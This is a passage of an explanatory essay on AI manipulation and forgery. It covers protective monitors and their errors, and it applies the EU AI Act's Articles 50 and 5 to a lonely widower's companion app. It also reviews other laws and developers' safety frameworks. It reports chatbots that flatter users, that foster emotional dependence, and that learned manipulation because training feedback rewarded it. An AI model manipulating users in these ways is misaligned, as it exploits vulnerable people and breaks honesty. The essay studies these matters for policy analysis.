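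Definitions of manipulation differ, and the choice of definition affects what a defence would catch. Cohen (2020), in *Manipulation and Deception*, argues that some manipulation causes false beliefs without being deception, so a false belief alone doesn't show whether someone was manipulated or deceived. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which presents an interface for exposing a chatbot's tactics, defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. A tool that looked only for hidden objectives might miss a chatbot that flattered users without having one. The animated dog checked for flattery, but its category of harmful advice was broad enough to include encouragement to eat rich food on holiday.

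Two researchers from the dog study checked a sample of the chatbot's replies and agreed about 91% of the time on whether a tactic was present. Agreement was much lower in Liang and colleagues' study, where it was barely above chance. But the dog study's scripted tactics were blatant. In one, the chatbot was supposed to claim a memory of its own, such as the smell of bread.

Stricter defences could also block help that people want, because helpers use some of the same methods as manipulators. A therapist remembers what a client has said, builds trust over months and then challenges a belief. A teacher praises a nervous pupil, and a doctor mentions a real danger to persuade a patient to stop smoking. A monitor that looks for growing intimacy followed by talk of money might flag a therapist for sending a client an invoice.

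There is some evidence that teaching people to resist manipulation also makes them resist legitimate appeals. In the study by Fan and colleagues, the tutorial group was less likely to give to Save the Children, though the study was too small to be sure about any one scenario. Among people who did pay, those who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity than the comparison group ($72 against $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 against $61), so they may have become more discerning as well as more resistant. Orchinik and Rand haven't tested their warning on beneficial persuasion, and it might also make a chatbot less effective at talking people out of conspiracy theories.

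The objection is much stronger against blocking than against alerts. A patient who sees a mistaken alert can ignore it and still take the doctor's advice, but a blocked message may never reach them. So monitors with high error rates should only show alerts, and companies could reserve blocking for narrower cases, such as a request to send money to a known scam site.

### Trusting the protector

A protective assistant would read private conversations and speak up just as someone was making a decision, so it would be well placed to manipulate them. It could also do harm by accident. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a study in which faulty monitors steered people away from accurate information.

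Tarsney would make defensive systems compulsory only if there were very strong assurance that their training was politically neutral, for example because a random sample of the population rated their answers. Otherwise, AI companies could adopt them as an industry standard, or non-profit groups could offer them as browser extensions. A voluntary extension is less open to political abuse, but the people who most need it may never install it. The widower, for example, is unlikely to look for protection from something he thinks of as a friend.

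A second adviser can be useful without being perfectly trustworthy if it makes different mistakes from the first, just as a second person approving a payment can catch errors the first one missed. Its mistakes are more likely to be different if another organisation runs it and earns nothing from the user's choice. The adviser doesn't have to be software, and the widower's neighbour could fill the role.

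## How does the law treat each of the two?

Companies that profit from keeping people talking may not adopt such protections unless the law requires it. Rules against forgery are usually easier to write and enforce than rules against manipulation, because an inspector can check for something concrete, such as a fake image or a missing notice. Enforcing a rule against manipulation requires proof of how a system influenced a person, what the person would otherwise have done, and often that serious harm followed or was likely. The European Union's AI Act addresses forgery mainly in Article 50 and manipulation mainly in Article 5.

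### Marks and notices

The European Commission (2026) sets out four duties in its guidelines on Article 50. Some fall on the "provider", which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and others on the "deployer", which uses one professionally.

| Article | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| **50(1)** | Provider of a system that interacts with people | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI |
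| **50(2)** | Provider of a system that generates or alters images, video, audio or text | Put a machine-readable mark in the output |
| **50(3)** | Deployer of a system that recognises emotions or sorts people by biometric data | Tell the people exposed to it |
| **50(4)** | Deployer that makes deepfakes, or publishes AI text on matters of public interest | Disclose that AI made or altered the content |

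There are exceptions, such as when it is obvious that someone is talking to a machine, or when an editor has reviewed a text and a publisher takes responsibility for it. An inspector may have to decide what counts as obvious, but can usually find a breach by looking at the product. For example, a notice hidden in the terms and conditions isn't enough.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July, gives providers of generators that were already on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. Chatbot providers got no extra time to disclose that their chatbots are AI.

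The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Companies can also follow a voluntary code on marking and labelling, published in June 2026. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the code generally requires more than one layer of machine-readable marking. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce Article 50, and anyone can complain to them. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller firms. The duties are only two months old, so there has been little time to see how strictly the authorities will apply them.

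These rules would do little for the accounts clerk. The Act exempts "purely personal" activity, but the Commission doesn't count crime as purely personal, so the law requires the thief to label his cloned voice as artificial, which he obviously won't do. The duty on the company that sold him the cloning software is more useful, since an honest company may comply. But a mark in the audio helps the clerk only if it survives the phone call and something at her end can read it.

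The Omnibus also added an outright ban on using AI to make child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, reports that the transition period for this ban ends on 2 December 2026. An authority that finds an app producing such images can act without showing that the images deceived or harmed anyone in particular.

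### What someone has to prove about manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) bans certain manipulative AI systems. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the ban applies only if four conditions are all met.

1. **Market or use.** Someone has put the AI system on the market, put it into service or used it.
2. **Technique.** The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
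3. **Effect.** The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. **Harm.** The resulting behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the behaviour and from the behaviour to the harm.

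The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate, although the word "purposefully" seems to require intent. The Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because human feedback in training rewarded them, which is what Williams and colleagues observed with their simulated users. Providers have a defence if the behaviour was incidental and they had taken suitable steps to prevent harm.

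The guidelines define deceptive techniques as presenting "false or misleading information", so a statement doesn't have to be false to count as deceptive. They cite a ruling under EU consumer law that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a consumer's decision. The investment fund's chatbot, which presents five favourable facts out of ten, could therefore meet the second condition.

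The fourth condition excludes much of what researchers call manipulation. In one of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking, and the ban doesn't apply because significant harm is unlikely. Akbulut and colleagues would still find process harm there, since the chatbot bypasses the smoker's judgement, but Article 5 also requires outcome harm or a reasonable likelihood of it.

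The Act doesn't define "significant harm". Under the guidelines, the harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and authorities should consider how severe and reversible it is, whether it builds up over time, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises and temporary discomfort don't count as significant harm.

Article 5(1)(b) is similar but protects particular groups. It bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty. An authority must still show a material distortion of behaviour and actual or likely significant harm, but need not show that the system impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission explains that these groups are already less able to make such decisions or protect themselves.

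Breaking either ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover. Because the fines are the highest in the Act, the Commission says authorities should interpret the bans narrowly. This protects ordinary advertisers from vague accusations, but it also means that companies will tend to win doubtful cases, which are common in manipulation.

### The widower's app under both articles

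The widower's companion app is genuine, discloses that it is AI and makes only true statements, so an authority has little to object to under Article 50. The Commission thinks one prominent notice is enough for most chatbots but expects periodic reminders from companion apps, because users may become attached to them. If the company adds reminders and marks the app's output, it has probably met its duties. It would also have to tell him if the app inferred his mood from his voice, but not if it worked out from his messages that he is sad, because the Act's definition of emotion recognition covers only biometric data.

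Reminders are unlikely to change how he spends his evenings, because he already knows it is AI. But complying with Article 50 doesn't protect the company from Article 5. The Commission notes that a deceptive technique can distort people's behaviour despite a notice, and that the ban may then apply.

The company plainly meets Article 5(1)(a)'s condition of having put the app on the market, but it is arguable whether the app used a manipulative or deceptive technique. Reminding a lonely man of two sad dinners when he is considering a third might exploit a psychological vulnerability, and leaving out the dinners he enjoyed might mislead him. A single remark could be incidental, so an authority would want to know whether the app regularly responds this way when users mention going out, and what the company did to prevent it.

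The effect is harder to prove, because the authority has to show that he would probably have gone to dinner otherwise. Authorities normally ask how a practice would affect an average person, which doesn't suit a remark about one man's daughter, but the guidelines let them consider the specific person when manipulation is highly personalised. Comparing users with and without the app's memory would help, but only the company could easily do that.

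The case would probably fail on harm. One missed dinner is far below the threshold. A year of them might reach it if the widower became depressed or dependent on the app, since the guidelines count cumulative and long-lasting effects. Their example of harm covered by the ban is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, with potential consequences as serious as suicide. Their example of a lawful companion app makes itself more appealing and keeps users more engaged, but is not likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment. The widower's app could be either, depending on facts about his health that would not appear in any transcript. The company could also argue that grief caused his decline, because the guidelines exclude harm from outside factors that the company could not reasonably have foreseen.

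Article 5(1)(b) may not help him either. Under the guidelines, loneliness is not a "specific" social or economic situation, because anyone can experience it, although exploiting it may still fall under Article 5(1)(a). If he were 85 and the app exploited his failing memory, the ban could protect him because of his age, but the app might be just as bad for a lonely man of 50 without that protection.

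The app could therefore break the law, but an authority would struggle to prove it and would probably lose on the facts described. Consumer law may offer an easier case against the company. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive requires only that a practice be likely to affect an average consumer's "transactional decision", and the harm need not be significant. Such decisions clearly include paying for another year of the app, but not staying home from dinner.

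### Rules that avoid proving manipulation

American law shows the same difference between the two routes. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish certain intimate images without consent, including AI forgeries. For a forged image of an adult, prosecutors must show that the publisher intended harm or caused it. But the Act requires platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, who doesn't have to prove harm.

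Forgery rules become harder to defend when they cover political speech. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes for violating the constitutional right to free speech. Officials enforcing such a law have to decide which fakes are deceptive and which are satire, so they can't simply check whether an image is fake.

Some states regulate the features of companion chatbots. New York requires operators to tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. Operators must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, also requires suicide procedures, as well as break reminders for users the operator knows are minors. An earlier version would have stopped companion apps from using unpredictable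 rewards to keep people engaged, but legislators removed that part. These laws may help a teenager in crisis, but they would only give the widower another notice that he is not talking to a human.

China's approach comes closer to addressing his problem. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published the draft of its 2026 rules on human-like AI services. The draft prohibited providers from making it a design goal to replace social interaction, control users psychologically or induce dependence. It also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and an easy way to leave. A regulator could test the exit rule by saying goodbye to the app, much as De Freitas and colleagues did, without having to show that anyone suffered. A provider's design goals are harder to prove, especially if the app learned its behaviour in training. The draft also banned "emotional traps"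 that lead to unreasonable decisions, which gives officials wide discretion over what counts as unreasonable.

The UK avoids much of this difficulty for authorised payment fraud by making banks and other payment firms reimburse most victims. The requirement took effect in October 2024 and covers up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half, which gives both a reason to stop the payment. The victim has to show that a fraudster deceived them into paying, but not whether the fraudster used a cloned voice, months of feigned affection or both. A firm can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable in a way that affected their ability to protect themselves.

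The scheme has gaps that affect both routes. It covers only consumers, charities and very small businesses, so the clerk's employer would probably bear its own loss. Victims must claim within 13 months of the last payment, but some victims of romance fraud take years to accept what happened. The scheme also excludes payments abroad and transfers to an account the victim controls, such as one at a cryptocurrency exchange, which is often how money reaches a fake investment site. It does not help the widower, because he has made no fraudulent payment.

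Reimbursement might make customers careless, since someone else bears most of the loss. This objection seems weak for romance fraud, because victims who believe in the relationship don't expect to need a refund. It is stronger for purchase scams, where a buyer may knowingly take a chance on a suspiciously cheap phone.

### What developers have promised

The AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025 and separate from the code on marking content, explains how they can comply. Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation covers strategic distortion of the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. Google,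 OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, while Meta refused. Developers have to look for this risk before anyone is harmed, which Article 5 does not directly require. However, a case involving one man is far below the scale the code describes.

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets capability levels at which the company must consider extra safeguards. A model reaches the manipulation level if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably result. Again, the threshold concerns scale and the misuse of a model, rather than an app that manipulates its users because that keeps them talking.

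OpenAI moved in the opposite direction in April 2025, when it removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework. The first version, from 2023, had included persuasion as a category, and OpenAI rated GPT-4o "medium" on it. Under the revised framework, OpenAI tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy, where "severe" means something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

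Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune that the change was a mistake because language models were becoming so persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a technology policy researcher, objected that persuasion can be extremely dangerous for some people, such as children or those who understand little about AI.

OpenAI's decision is easier to defend if the framework is only for catastrophes. The large persuasion experiments found modest changes in opinion that mostly faded, unlike the effects of a sudden disaster. But those experiments also show that persuasion can be measured, and harm can be serious without killing thousands of people. OpenAI later promised to block launches over sycophancy, so it can set a stricter standard outside the framework. It can also change that policy, but it is still committed to assessing harmful manipulation because it signed the EU code.
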